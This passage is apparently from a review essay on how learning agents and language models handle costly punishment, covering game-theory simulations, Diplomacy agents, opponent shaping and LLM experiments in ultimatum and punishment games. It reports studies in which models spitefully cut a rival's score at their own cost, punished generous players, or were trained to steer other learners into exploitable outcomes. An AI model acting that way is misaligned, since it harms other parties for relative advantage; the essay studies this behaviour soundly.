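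*Evolution of fairness in hybrid populations with specialised AI agents* (Song, Cimpeanu and colleagues, 2026) simulates 100 human proposers, who offer 0.5 or 0.1, and 100 human responders. Both groups tend to copy successful members of their own group. Song and colleagues added AI responders programmed to always reject the low offer. One of these AI responders was enough to make both groups fair when the simulated people gave little weight to payoffs in deciding whom to copy, but it took about 58 when they almost always copied whoever earned more.

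AI proposers that always offered 0.5 were much less effective, and they had no effect under strong selection. But when AI proposers offered 0.5 only to responders who would have rejected anything lower, about eight of them were enough to make both groups fair, even under strong selection. These proposers made it profitable to be willing to reject low offers. In a different setting, an AI that gives in only to people who would carry out their threats might also teach people to make credible threats, including unfair ones.

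The AI responders persist because Song and colleagues programmed them not to learn. A machine loses 0.1 each time it rejects a low offer, while any improvement in later offers benefits responders in general. If the machines learned by copying successful responders, they would face the same pressure as the simulated people to accept low offers.

### Rules carried over from repeated play

An agent may also reject a low offer in a one-off encounter because it learned to do so in repeated ones. Gale and colleagues explain human rejections in the laboratory this way, much as Tooby does. They add that a shopper who refuses a poor offer in everyday life can simply look elsewhere, and that people also tip in restaurants they will never visit again.

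The calculation for the Q-learners shows how easily this could happen. Rejecting 0.3 in a repeated relationship gained the responder 1.5 overall if the proposer gave in after one round, while rejecting it in a one-off encounter loses 0.3. Suppose an agent can't tell the two situations apart, and a share *p* of its encounters are repeated. Always rejecting is then better than always accepting if

1.5*p* − 0.3(1 − *p*) > 0,

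which is true when *p* is above one sixth. The agent could lose money in five out of six encounters and still be following the better of the two rules. Its rejections in the one-off encounters are costly execution.

An agent that can tell the situations apart has a reason to learn a separate rule for each. If nothing it observes indicates that a partner won't return or that a round is the last, it has to use the same rule for both. Even with such a sign, the agent needs enough experience of low offers in one-off encounters to learn what the sign means. It may not get that experience if its readiness to reject low offers has already taught its training partners to make fair ones.

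The tabular Q-learners in these studies can't demonstrate this kind of carry-over, because a table stores a separate value for each situation and a lesson from one doesn't automatically spread to another. What the agent learned in repeated encounters would leave its values for one-off encounters unchanged if the table had separate entries for the two, and if they shared an entry, the agent couldn't treat them differently. An agent that uses a neural network generalises between similar situations, so it could apply a rule learned in repeated encounters to a one-off encounter even if it could in principle tell them apart.

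The small ultimatum game suggests that later training on one-off encounters could fail to remove the rule. Suppose 80% of responders have learned from repeated play to reject low offers, and half of the proposers start by making low offers. After learning from one-off encounters, about 70% of responders would still reject low offers. If only 60% started with the habit, it would disappear. A strong habit persists only if proposers learn to make fair offers before responders learn to accept low ones. Training must also end before occasional low offers gradually weaken the habit, unless noise or a bonus keeps renewing it.

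The cost may appear only after training. Suppose a developer stops the agent's learning and has it bargain with strangers who don't know its history. Some will make low offers that its training partners had learned to avoid. The agent will reject those offers and lose money each time, and it can no longer learn from the losses.

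## Punishment learned by neural agents in shared environments

The simulated learners described so far chose from short lists of plans or kept a table of values. Agents run by neural networks can act in more complex environments, where they have to learn how to harm another agent and when it is worthwhile. Most experiments with such agents date from 2020 to 2023 and used networks that are small by current standards. They still show how learners respond to what they lose by punishing, as long as we distinguish between punishment that agents learned through the game's own rewards and punishment that designers programmed or added rewards for.

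### When punishing loses points and when it earns them

Köster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2020), in *Silly rules improve the capacity of agents to learn stable enforcement*, trained groups of 12 agents to gather berries on a grid, with eight playing at a time. Each berry was worth 4 points. One of the 24 kinds was poisonous, and an agent that ate it earned only 1 point per berry, starting 100 steps later. Agents could hit one another with a beam, which took 35 points from the target and 20 from the agent that used it.

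One version of the game had no rules about what to eat. A second version had a taboo on the poisonous berry. An agent that broke the taboo appeared to the others in a different colour, and whoever hit this marked agent received 35 points, for a net gain of 15. A third version added a "silly" taboo on a harmless berry, with the same marking and reward. The environment marked offenders, so the agents never had to work out what counted as an offence.

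The agents soon learned not to hit unmarked agents, and they learned it fastest in the version without rules, where hitting anyone was a pure loss. Hits on marked agents rose as the agents' aim improved, then fell as they learned to avoid the forbidden berries. Without a taboo, they never learned to avoid the poison. The silly taboo gave them more practice at punishing, and groups that had it earned more in the middle of training. The team developed the work in *Spurious normativity enhances learning of compliance and enforcement behavior in artificial agents*, published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in 2022.

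Punishing a marked agent immediately earned the punisher 15 points, so it isn't an example of carrying out a threat at a loss. Agents did lose 20 points for hitting an unmarked agent, but they were free to stop, and did. This is only weak evidence about threats, because the unmarked agents hadn't refused anyone anything. Some groups with a single taboo later went back to hitting unmarked agents. Köster and colleagues note that such instability is common when neural networks learn by reinforcement, so the relapses may not reflect a disposition to punish.

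Dasgupta and Musolesi (2023), in *Investigating the Impact of Direct Punishment on the Emergence of Cooperation*, had five agents play the prisoner's dilemma in pairs, a game in which a player can harm its partner by defecting. They played ten rounds per episode for 2,000 episodes. After each round, either an agent could punish its partner or an uninvolved agent could punish one of the players, depending on the version. The punisher lost 10 points and the target lost 3. If the target had defected, the designers gave the punisher back 7 points under one scheme, for a net loss of 3, and 12 under the other, for a net gain of 2.

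Punishing a defector also improved the punisher's public reputation, and in some versions agents chose their partners by reputation, so a punisher might recover its loss by attracting better partners. Even so, no group learned to punish or settled on cooperation when punishing a defector meant a net loss of 3. All of them did both when it meant a net gain of 2.

| Study | Target | Punisher's immediate result | Target's loss | What the agents learned |
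|---|---|---|---|---|
| Köster and colleagues | Unmarked agent | −20 | 35 | To stop, with some relapses |
| Köster and colleagues | Marked agent | +15 | 35 | To punish |
| Dasgupta and Musolesi | Defector, small rebate | −3 | 3 | Not to punish |
| Dasgupta and Musolesi | Defector, large rebate | +2 | 3 | To punish |

In both studies, the agents learned to punish only where it brought them an immediate gain. Two features of the prisoner's dilemma experiment limit how far this result extends. First, punishment was inefficient, since the punisher lost a net 3 points to take 3 from a defector. Even the most expensive punishment in the Virginia Tech experiment took 3 dollars from the target for every dollar the punisher gave up, and people rarely used it. Second, in the version where partners punished each other, punishment couldn't influence the next round, because the network that chose an agent's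 next move received only the two players' last moves, not whether anyone had just punished the agent. Punishment could change a partner's habits only over many episodes of learning.

With the larger rebate, groups that relied on uninvolved punishers were still punishing some cooperators at the end of training, at a loss of 10 points each time. Dasgupta and Musolesi suggest that cooperation spread so quickly that these agents saw too few defectors to learn whom to punish. The agents also made at least a fifth of their punishment decisions at random throughout training, to keep exploring. Errors and exploration could therefore explain the punishment without any learned willingness to accept a loss, and the cooperators had done nothing to provoke it.

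### Agents with a built-in motive to punish

Designers can also reward punishment inside the agent's own objective. Vinitsky, Köster and colleagues (2021), in *A learning agent that acquires social norms from public sanctions*, gave each agent a second network, a classifier, that learned from every use of a punishing beam in the group. The classifier predicted whether the group would punish the behaviour now in view. An agent that used the beam then received a bonus or a penalty on top of its score in the game:

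+α if the classifier put the chance of group punishment at 50% or more

−β if the classifier put it below 50%.

In the main experiments, the penalty for punishing out of line with the group (β) was twice the reward for punishing in line with it (α). One hit from the beam froze the target for 25 steps. A second hit soon afterwards took 10 points from the target and removed it from the game for another 25 steps. The punisher mainly lost time, because an agent using the beam couldn't move or work in the same step.

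Vinitsky and colleagues tested these agents in two games that require both effort and agreement. In one, berries grow faster if everyone plants the same colour, but half the agents prefer red and half prefer green. In the other, apples grow only if agents clean up pollution, and they must concentrate on one of its two types. Groups with the built-in motive agreed on a colour or a type of pollution more often than ordinary learners, and earned more even after subtracting the penalties they suffered. They punished about as often as ordinary learners in the berry game and more often in the cleaning game.

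Ordinary learners also used the beam, because driving off a rival leaves more berries for the agent that fires. The bonus led agents to target those that planted nothing or planted the wrong colour instead. Even with the bonus, some groups settled on blue berries, which no agent preferred, and used punishment to make one another grow them.

The bonus doesn't count as a gain by the material standard, so these agents could punish at a loss. In one test, Vinitsky and colleagues set α and β to 0.9, which is less than an apple was worth, so an agent would give up almost an apple, but no more, to punish someone the group disapproved of. They report earnings for whole groups, so we can't tell how often individual punishers ended up worse off. The agents could choose not to punish, but they would then forgo a reward their designers had added, so the experiment can't show that the game alone would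 produce a motive to punish.

The study by Vinitsky and colleagues does suggest how a neural network might lose a threat it has learned. They stopped the classifiers from learning after 50 million steps. When they let the learning continue, group earnings rose early and then fell. They couldn't establish the cause, but one possibility they raise is that once punishment has eliminated a behaviour, the classifier gets no more examples of it and forgets that the group punished it. An untested threat survives in the small ultimatum game because nothing weakens it, but in a neural network, whatever the agent learns next may overwrite it.

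Yaman, Leibo and colleagues (2022) state in *The emergence of division of labor through decentralized social sanctioning* that their simulated individuals do not decide whether to sanction. The individuals are simple learners without neural networks, who pick roles such as farmer or soldier. A table of rules sets how much each role rewards or fines every other role, and a search process keeps changes to the table that raise the group's average payoff. The model shows how useful a fixed habit of punishment can be to a group, but it isn't evidence that a learner would keep punishing if it could stop.

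### Retaliation in the board game Diplomacy

In the board game Diplomacy, agents have more to lose. Seven players compete for a majority of 34 supply centres on a map of Europe, and they need each other's help to make much progress. They negotiate before each turn, then reveal their moves simultaneously, and the rules don't require them to keep their promises.

Kramár, Eccles and colleagues (2022), in *Negotiation and honesty in artificial intelligence methods*, began with agents that had learned by imitating human games and then by reinforcement, and added a procedure for making agreements with other players. Agents that broke agreements whenever it seemed useful won two or three times as often as agents that always kept them. The researchers then programmed some agents to retaliate. From the moment another player broke an agreement, such an agent chose its moves, for the rest of the game,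 to maximise

own chance of winning − α × the offender's chance of winning.

They set the weight α to 1. Suppose one move would leave the agent with a 20% chance of winning and the offender with 25%, and another would leave them with 15% and 10%. An agent that wants only to win plays the first. The sanctioning agent plays the second, because 15 − 10 is greater than 20 − 25. It gives up five percentage points of its own chances to take 15 from the offender. In the threat game, a weight of just over one fifteenth was enough to make a threatener carry out its threat, so an agent with a weight of 1 is very spiteful.

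When most players sanctioned offenders, agents that broke agreements freely won less often than the agents they had cheated. Refusing to deal with an offender again also reduced its advantage, but by less. Kramár and colleagues next optimised an offender against six sanctioning agents, letting it choose when to start breaking agreements. It learned to wait until betrayal offered a large gain and the others could do little in return. In one version of the game it kept 99.8% of its agreements, and when it did betray a partner, it did so on average in turn 82 of about 101. It won only 1.7% more often than the sanctioning agents.

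The sanctions therefore worked well as a threat, but carrying them out could substantially reduce the sanctioning agent's own chance of winning and brought it little later benefit. The offenders that broke agreements freely didn't change their behaviour in response, and no reputation carried over into the next game. A sanction could still help indirectly, since only one player can win. If the players' chances of winning add up to 100%, taking six percentage points from an offender gives the other six players one point each on average. But the sanctioning agents would also make moves that lost them far more than one point.

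The agents weren't free to stop retaliating, because the researchers had written retaliation into their objective and held the underlying networks fixed. Kramár and colleagues examined what might happen if agents could learn whether to sanction, and found that a sanctioning population is nearly, but not fully, stable. When sanctioning reduces an agent's own reward, the agent has an incentive to stop, so learning from reward alone could gradually remove the behaviour that keeps the others honest.

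### Learning held close to human play

An agent trained purely by self-play, against copies of itself, has no incentive to keep a human habit that loses points. Dharna, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Finds A Way*, quote the DeepMind researcher David Silver on an example from the board game Go. AlphaGo Zero, which learned by self-play, rediscovered the corner openings that people had refined over centuries, then dropped some of them in favour of its own. Self-play agents in Diplomacy might likewise drop human-style retaliation, if they discovered it at all.

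Developers sometimes want to prevent such drift, because an agent that plays unlike a person cooperates badly with people. Jacob, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search*, did so by charging the agent for departing from human play. They first trained a network to imitate human players. Let τ(*a*) be the probability that this network gives to action *a*, and π(*a*) the probability that the agent gives to it. The agent then maximises

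expected score − λ × Σ π(*a*) log(π(*a*) / τ(*a*)),

where Σ means adding up over all the available actions. The sum, known as the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero if the agent acts exactly as the imitation network would, and grows as the two diverge. The number λ sets the price of diverging. When λ is zero the agent cares only about its score, and when λ is very large it simply imitates.

If *Q*(*a*) is the score the agent expects from action *a*, the best policy under this formula makes π(*a*) proportional to

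τ(*a*) × e^(*Q*(*a*)/λ).

The agent thus starts from what people do and shifts towards actions that score better. Suppose it has to choose between retaliating against a player who has wronged it and letting the matter drop, and retaliation would lower its expected score by *c*. Its odds of retaliating are then

human odds of retaliating × e^(−*c*/λ).

At Virginia Tech, people carried out 43% of the threats that their partners defied. The table applies this human rate to an agent whose score runs from 0 to 1 and which would lose 0.01 by retaliating. The combination is invented, but Diplomacy researchers have used these values of λ.

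| λ | Chance that the agent retaliates |
|---|---|
| Very large (pure imitation) | 43% |
| 0.1 | 41% |
| 0.01 | 22% |
| 0.001 | 0.003% |
| 0 (score only) | 0% |

The penalty can therefore preserve nearly all of a human habit or almost none of it. It also preserves retaliation better when the agent loses less by retaliating. With λ at 0.1, an agent that stood to lose 0.3 instead of 0.01 would retaliate about 4% of the time, even if people still retaliated 43% of the time.

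Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, added the penalty for departing from human moves to self-play to train Diplodocus, an agent for a version of Diplomacy without messages. In a tournament of 200 games, each with one agent and six people, two variants of Diplodocus ranked first and third. DORA, which had learned by self-play without human data, came 32nd out of 43. These results give developers a practical reason to keep their agents close to human play, even if that also preserves other human habits.

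Diplodocus used different values of λ for itself and for other players. When predicting the others' moves, it assumed values between 0.0001 and 0.1, which allowed for some of them acting much as people do. After the first turn, it chose its own moves with λ at 0.0001. At that value, it would almost never retaliate if doing so lowered its expected score by 0.01, though it could still predict revenge from its opponents.

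Three expert players reviewed games without knowing which agent was which, and their comments fit this reading. One wrote that DORA didn't seem "to understand or account for vindictiveness" and that it repeatedly expected a neighbour not to attack. An agent that has only played against copies of itself would make that mistake if the copies didn't hold grudges. Another expert noticed that the Diplodocus variant trained to stay closer to human play often tried to side with a player who was attacking it. However, these are impressions from seven games per agent, and hitting back is often the best move in Diplomacy.

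Nobody in this line of work measured whether the penalty preserves costly retaliation. Jacob et al. and Bakhtin et al. judged their agents by their results and by how often they predicted a human player's move. DORA predicted only 29% of human orders, which confirms that self-play strays far from human play, but the figure doesn't distinguish retaliation from other moves. The question also matters for language models, because developers often use a penalty of the same form during reinforcement learning to keep a model close to the one it started from.

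### Agents that shape what others learn

The learners in the berry and prisoner's dilemma experiments treated the other agents as part of the scenery. They adjusted to how others behaved, but didn't take into account that their own actions would change what the others learned. Opponent shaping is a family of methods that does. The best-known early method is LOLA, from *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness* (Foerster, Chen and colleagues, 2018). Let *V*₁ be the first agent's expected score, and let θ₁ and θ₂ be the settings of the two agents' policies. An ordinary learner adjusts θ₁ to raise

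*V*₁(θ₁, θ₂),

which takes the other agent as it is. A LOLA agent adjusts θ₁ to raise

*V*₁(θ₁, θ₂ + Δθ₂),

where Δθ₂ is the step that the other agent is about to take as it learns. Because this step depends on what the first agent does, the first agent can choose its behaviour partly for the lesson it teaches.

In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, pairs of ordinary learners usually ended up defecting, while pairs of LOLA agents learned a form of tit-for-tat, cooperating with agents that cooperated and defecting against those that defected. Vinitsky and colleagues point out that the method requires each agent to have access to the other's policy, which rivals would seldom grant. *Model-Free Opponent Shaping* (Lu, Willi and colleagues, 2022) removed that requirement by treating the other agent's entire training as one long game. The resulting agent learned to use the kind of extortion that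 Press and Dyson had described against an ordinary learner, but two such agents cooperated with each other.

Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi extended the approach to language models in *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (2025). Their trained models steered other learning models into exploitable outcomes in the prisoner's dilemma and in chicken, a game in which each side does best if the other gives way. Exploiting a learner raises the exploiter's score, so this isn't a case of carrying out a threat at a net loss.

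Shaping changes how long an agent keeps punishing. Suppose that in the original threat game, each time the threatener carries out its threat, the target becomes permanently one percentage point more likely to give in and hand over 10. That increase is worth 0.1 per later encounter, so the threatener recovers its loss of 2 after 20 of them. An ordinary learner that considers only the immediate result would stop carrying out threats because each one loses 2. A shaping agent would continue until about 20 encounters remained, then back down because too few would be left to recover the loss.

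That calculation assumes the target is still learning. A developer might train a shaping agent against learners and then deploy it against systems whose training has ended. If the agent couldn't tell the difference, it would keep giving up 2 to teach a target that could no longer learn. Two shaping agents could also punish each other for a long time if each mistook the other for an ordinary learner that would soon give in.

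## What language models do when punishing costs them

A language model goes through several kinds of training, each of which could change how readily it punishes at a loss. It first learns to predict the next word in a vast collection of human writing, which includes feuds, trade wars, revenge stories and many descriptions of the ultimatum game. The resulting base model continues a text much as people would. Developers then train it to give answers that human evaluators approve of, which AI researchers call alignment. Since late 2024, developers have also trained many models to reason at length before answering, mostly by rewarding correct solutions in subjects such as mathematics and programming.

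Models trained on human text should tend to punish unfairness, as people do. Reasoning should weaken this tendency, because working out the payoffs shows that punishing loses points. Training on evaluators' approval could strengthen or weaken it, depending on what the evaluators think of the punishment.

### What evaluators approve of

Alignment often works like the training that kept Diplomacy agents close to human play. In *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive*, Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart (2026) give a formula of the same form for the best policy, but the evaluators' reward replaces the expected score, and the base model replaces the network that imitates people. Here λ sets the penalty for departing from the base model.

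Suppose a base model would retaliate 43% of the time, the rate at which people at Virginia Tech carried out their threats when defied. If evaluators give restraint a reward 2λ higher than retaliation, the rate falls to about 9%. If they give retaliation the higher reward by the same margin, it rises to about 85%.

Shapira and colleagues expect evaluators to favour answers that are cooperative, fair and socially appropriate, so an aligned model would reflect what people endorse more than what they do. To test this, they compared 120 base models with their aligned versions on 10,050 decisions that people had made in bargaining, price negotiation, persuasion and repeated two-choice games such as the prisoner's dilemma. They gave each model the rules and the history up to a decision, then recorded the probability it assigned to each choice, such as accepting or rejecting an offer. They judged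 a model by how closely these probabilities correlated with people's actual choices.

Base models predicted play better in 213 comparisons and aligned models in 22. In games that people played only once, however, aligned models predicted better, by 57 to 14. In the bargaining games, aligned models were better at predicting the first round, by 61 to 32, but base models were better from the second round on, by 82 to 4. Shapira and colleagues conclude that alignment hides the reciprocity and retaliation that build up as people deal with each other repeatedly.

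The data are consistent with that conclusion but don't establish it. Correlation measures how well a model's probabilities track people's choices, so an aligned model could score badly by expecting too little retaliation or by expecting it at the wrong moments. Shapira and colleagues also stress that predicting people's choices differs from playing the game. The difference is smaller here than it sounds, because the standard prompt described the participant's role and left the model to fill in the decision. In bargaining and negotiation, base models outperformed aligned models about as often with that prompt as with one that asked them to predict what a human would do.

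*LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (Teo, 2026) reports how base and aligned versions of the Qwen 2.5 models played a public goods game. Four players each receive 20 tokens a round and decide how many to put into a shared pot. Each token in the pot pays 0.4 tokens to every player, so contributing helps the group but loses the contributor 0.6 tokens. Aligned models made larger opening contributions than base models, and alignment had a larger effect on those contributions than any other setting Teo varied. Approval training therefore seems to make these models more generous at the start, as Shapira and colleagues would expect.

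A model can be generous and still punish others. Many people look down on someone who takes revenge over a small slight, but in the study by Henrich and colleagues, two thirds of the uninvolved players paid to punish someone who had kept all the money. If evaluators have similar views, alignment training might discourage a model from punishing on its own behalf but encourage it to punish on behalf of others.

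### Punishment with and without reasoning

Li and Shirado (2025), in *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models*, tested models in both positions. They compared a model that answered directly with one that reasoned first, using models from OpenAI, Google, DeepSeek and Anthropic. Each model played each game 100 times.

In the ultimatum game, the model stated the smallest offer it would accept out of 100 points. In the second-party punishment game, the model learned that it had given its partner 50 points and received nothing back. It could then give up 6 points to take 30 from the partner. In the third-party game, the model watched one participant gain 30 points by making another lose 50, and could give up 6 points to take 30 from the one who gained.

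| Model | Smallest acceptable offer (average, out of 100) | Punished on its own behalf (out of 100) | Punished on another's behalf (out of 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 10.0 | 13 | 98 |
| o1 (reasons first) | 6.8 | 4 | 59 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 9.2 | 100 | 100 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking (reasons first) | 7.6 | 74 | 81 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 10.0 | 90 | 95 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (reasons first) | 21.9 | 79 | 100 |

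GPT-4o behaved as one might expect from approval training. It seldom punished a partner who had let it down, but almost always punished someone who had taken from a stranger. People may be more inclined to punish on their own behalf, which Marlowe and colleagues found to be the more basic habit. Gemini 2.0 Flash and DeepSeek-V3 had also gone through alignment, yet they punished readily in both cases. Either evaluators at different companies reward different things, or something else explains GPT-4o's pattern.

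Reasoning reduced punishment on the model's own behalf in all four families, but its other effects varied. OpenAI's and Google's reasoning models also punished less on behalf of others and accepted lower offers, although o1's smallest acceptable offer was so little below GPT-4o's that the difference could be chance. DeepSeek-R1 demanded more than twice as much as DeepSeek-V3 in the ultimatum game and punished every taker. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet changed in the same directions as DeepSeek's models when it reasoned first.

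The Claude comparison deserves more weight because it uses one model with reasoning switched on or off. GPT-4o and o1 are separate models that may differ in other ways, so reasoning may not account for the whole fall from 98 to 59. o1 still gave up points to punish more often than not. A subgame-perfect agent that wanted only points and expected no further interactions would never have done so.

Li and Shirado told the models that everything else, including future interaction, was uncertain. A model could therefore punish in the hope that better treatment later would make up for the loss. The models may still have been willing to punish at a net loss, but the experiment can't distinguish that from punishing for later gain.

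Reasoning affected cooperation more consistently, lowering it in every model family. In the prisoner's dilemma, GPT-4o cooperated 95 times out of 100 and o1 only 16. When Li and Shirado had GPT-4o reason through 15 steps in a public goods game, its cooperation rate dropped from 96% to 33%. But models that cooperate less don't always punish less. DeepSeek-R1 never cooperated in the prisoner's dilemma, yet it punished an uncooperative partner 79 times out of 100.

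These models came out in 2024 and early 2025 and were several generations old by late 2026, so the rates are best treated as historical. They still show that longer reasoning didn't reliably eliminate punishment, even in models that strongly tended to put their own points first.

### How the models compare with people

The ultimatum figures that Li and Shirado label acceptance rates are averages of the smallest offers the models would accept, so a lower figure means less readiness to punish. GPT-4o's average minimum was 10% of the sum, an offer that 56.5% of people refused in the study by Henrich and colleagues. Both studies had participants decide in advance what they would accept, a procedure that made people stricter in experiments by de Melo and colleagues.

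o1's minimums varied widely, with a mean of 6.8 points and a standard deviation of 14.2. Since a minimum cannot be below zero, most of its answers must have been very low, with a few much higher. A developer who ran the model once would probably see a very lenient negotiator, and might be surprised by a later refusal.

Studies can be compared using the envy weight from the inequity-aversion formula. *Decision and Gender Biases in Large Language Models* (Corazzini, Deriu and Guerzoni, 2025) cites typical human weights of 0.6 to 1.0, which imply that people refuse anything below about 27% to 33% of the sum. The average minimum each model would accept implies a weight of about 0.08 for o1, 0.13 for GPT-4o and 0.39 for DeepSeek-R1.

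Corazzini and colleagues also ran their own ultimatum games with Gemma-7B, a small model from Google, which usually accepted any positive offer. They estimate its envy weight at 0.454, which seems too high, because a responder who accepts 1 out of 10 can have a weight of at most 0.125. The estimate is higher because they included sums as small as 2, where even the smallest offer is a large share. With 4 to divide, a responder with a weight just below 0.5 would still accept 1.

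If a dislike of being behind explained the models' punishment, their envy weights should also predict how they treated the uncooperative partner. That partner ended up with 200 points and the model with 50. Spending 6 points to remove 30 from the partner narrows the gap by 24, which is worthwhile if the envy weight is above 6/24, or 0.25. The prediction holds for GPT-4o and o1, which are below this threshold and rarely punished, and for DeepSeek-R1, which is above it and usually punished. But Gemini 2.0 Flash and DeepSeek-V3 have weights of only about 0.11 and 0.13, and they punished 100 and 90 times out of 100. They accepted low offers that left them far behind, yet punished a partner who had left them behind by failing to return a favour. This pattern is consistent with a humanlike heuristic about reciprocity, not with a stable concern about unequal payoffs.

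### Giving a model an emotion

If anger and disgust drive people to reject low offers, a model that calculates without emotion should accept more of them. *Sparks of Rationality* (Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues, 2026) examined how reasoning and adding an emotion each affect a model's choices.

In the first test, models chose between a certain payment and a gamble. When the four-billion-parameter Qwen3 model reasoned before answering, it switched to the gamble almost exactly where the gamble's average payoff exceeded the certain payment, though it had not been told to maximise money. When models answered directly, their choices often barely depended on which option paid more. In the threat game, a model that followed average payoffs would back down, because punishing would cost it more than it gained.

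Reasoning did not make the models' economic choices fully consistent. For example, they strongly avoided gambles with unknown odds. They would also sell an object for less than they would pay to buy it, whereas people usually want more to sell.

Tak and colleagues introduced emotions in two ways. In-context priming uses words. The prompt tells the model to pretend to feel an emotion, usually with a few examples, and can adjust the strength with phrases such as "very low" or "very high". Representation-level steering changes the model's internal state instead. As a model processes text, each layer of its network produces a long list of numbers, *h*. The researchers used texts labelled by emotion to find a direction *v* in the space of these numbers that separates, say, sad writing from neutral writing. They then replaced *h* with

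*h* + β × *v* / ‖*v*‖

as the model wrote its answer. Dividing by ‖*v*‖, the length of *v*, leaves only its direction, and β sets how far the state moves. In the four-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, the intervention worked best in layers 25 and 26, with β between 20 and 40.

Prompts and vectors led to different reasoning. When the larger Qwen3 model, with eight billion parameters, was prompted to act angry and choose between $20 and $30, it reasoned about how an angry person would respond and answered that it was indifferent. With an anger vector instead, its reasoning became irritable and suspicious of a trick, but it still chose the $30. Prompts also tended to produce extreme behaviour. Even a mild instruction to be afraid could stop a model from gambling altogether, while vectors usually had smaller, more gradual effects.

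In the ultimatum game, models decided whether to accept or reject splits of $5 to $15. The 47 splits covered every whole-dollar offer from $1 to just under half the total. The model saw the actual offer before deciding and never dealt with the proposer again, so this set-up is closer to the one-shot game than Li and Shirado's. Inducing sadness or disgust raised the rejection rate in most models, as psychologists have found in people. The main exception was a version of Olmo 3, an open model with seven billion parameters, that answered without reasoning. Tak and colleagues report the changes as standardised effect sizes, which show the direction of the changes but not how many offers a model refused.

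The theories of human punishment described earlier are mostly about anger, which Tak and colleagues tested differently, by asking models to judge legal cases, such as one about a salesman who hides a defect in a car. When models reasoned before answering, anger tended to make them recommend harsher punishment. Switching reasoning off weakened or even reversed this effect in some of them. A model loses nothing by recommending a sentence, so this result concerns severity more than willingness to accept a loss.

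Reasoning therefore moves a model without an induced emotion towards the choice with the highest payoff, but it also makes models better at acting out an emotion they have been given. A company that tells its negotiating agent to behave like an angry customer could partly reverse the drop in rejected offers that reasoning causes. Tak and colleagues warn that someone could deliberately use emotional prompts to push a model towards punitive recommendations. An angry user might do something similar by accident, but a user's tone is a much weaker cue than an explicit instruction to pretend.

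### Punishment without a grievance

People who make threats usually punish in response to something the target did. Teo's experiments suggest that some small models punish for other reasons. After each round of the public goods game, players could assign up to ten punishment points to each other player. Each point cost the punisher 1 token and took 3 from the target, who didn't learn who had assigned it.

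In the human experiment that Teo used for comparison, the option to punish raised average contributions in the last round from 3.0 tokens to 15.2. It slightly lowered them in every size of Qwen 2.5 that Teo tested, by between 0.25 and 2.32 tokens. This may be partly because several models punished the wrong players. The models with 1.5, 7 and 14 billion parameters punished players more heavily if they had contributed more. Only the largest model, with 32 billion, clearly directed its punishment at low contributors.

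Some people also punish generous players, often to get back at those who have punished them. Teo found no sign of such retaliation in the models. The correlation between the punishment a model received in one round and the punishment it handed out in the next was between −0.13 and 0.12, depending on size. Two of the three models that punished generosity already did so in the first round, before anyone could have punished them.

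The study's design offers a simpler explanation for the missing revenge. The punishment prompt that Teo prints lists what each player contributed in the current round but doesn't mention earlier punishments, so a model answering it would have had no record of being punished. The low correlation is therefore little evidence about whether these models would retaliate if they knew someone had harmed them. The punishment of generous players is harder to attribute to the design, since the prompt listed their contributions, but Teo cautions that its strength and direction vary with the model's size and the prompt's wording. Teo also counted any answer the software couldn't read as zero punishment, so the models may have punished more than the data indicate.

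Envy could also motivate harm without a grievance. Ramamoorthy, Dhorajiya and colleagues (2025), in *neuralFOMO*, asked eight models to divide points between themselves and a rival model. One version of the game had these options:

| Option | The model receives | The rival receives |
|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 7 |
| B | 4 | 2 |
| C | 1 | −1 |
| D | −3 | −5 |

After its first choice, the model was told that it was ahead or behind and could change its choice. It was then told the rival's supposed choice and could change again. In one transcript, Qwen-3-30B started with A but switched to C after an aggressive move by the rival. The switch lowered its own score by 4 points and the rival's by 8. Ramamoorthy and colleagues call this spite, because the model explicitly put its relative position above its own score.

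C is a strange choice for a spiteful player. Suppose the model subtracts *k* points of satisfaction for every point the rival gets. B is better than C if *k* is below 1, and D is better than C if *k* is above 1. If *k* is exactly 1, the model cares only about its lead, which is 2 points under all three options, so it has no reason to choose C over B, which gives it 3 more points. The transcript therefore shows a model giving up points to hurt a rival, but not a consistent preference for doing so.

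The more common choice, B, may be more informative. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-V3 picked it every time in this version, and Mistral-Small-3.2-24B did so reliably. Choosing B over A means giving up 1 point to take 5 from the rival, the same terms as punishment in Li and Shirado's games, although the rival had done nothing to deserve it before the first choice. In one explanation, Claude described B as a "positive-sum outcome", even though A would have given the two models a combined 12 points and B only 6. Llama-4-Maverick went furthest, moving in a higher-stakes version to options that imposed large losses on the rival even when they reduced Llama's own score.

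These choices may not reflect a willingness to accept a loss. The instructions described a 100-point evaluation and whether the model was leading or trailing. A model might reasonably have taken the task to be a contest for rank, in which lowering a rival's score can help as much as raising its own. Ramamoorthy and colleagues also gave the models questionnaires adapted from human tests of envy, and some responded with talk of infuriating rivals. These replies are weaker evidence than the choices, because a model can produce resentful language without acting on it.

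### A bargaining agent that never walks away

Developers can leave costly punishment out of a bargaining agent. In *Beating the Pool, Not the Game*, Srivastava and Aqlan (2026) built an agent that follows fixed rules and uses no language model while playing. They entered it in a competition against people, AI agents and programs supplied by the organisers. In the bargaining part, two players take turns proposing how to divide a sum, and each player's share may lose value each round. A player who receives an offer can accept it, reject it and continue, or walk away, which leaves both with nothing.

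Walking away counts as carrying out the threat, because it destroys what both sides could still have shared. The agent never walks away. Rejecting an offer and continuing can also end with zero, but it keeps a deal possible, so it is never worse than walking away and often better. The agent rejects offers when it expects to get more by waiting. In the competition's separate price negotiations, it accepts any final-round offer that leaves it with a gain, which is consistent with backward induction.

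The agent also normally offers at least 37% of the sum to an opponent it knows is human but only 26% to one it knows is an AI agent, because people reject lopsided splits even when doing so costs them. Human players can therefore gain from their willingness to punish, even against an opponent that would never punish them in the same way.

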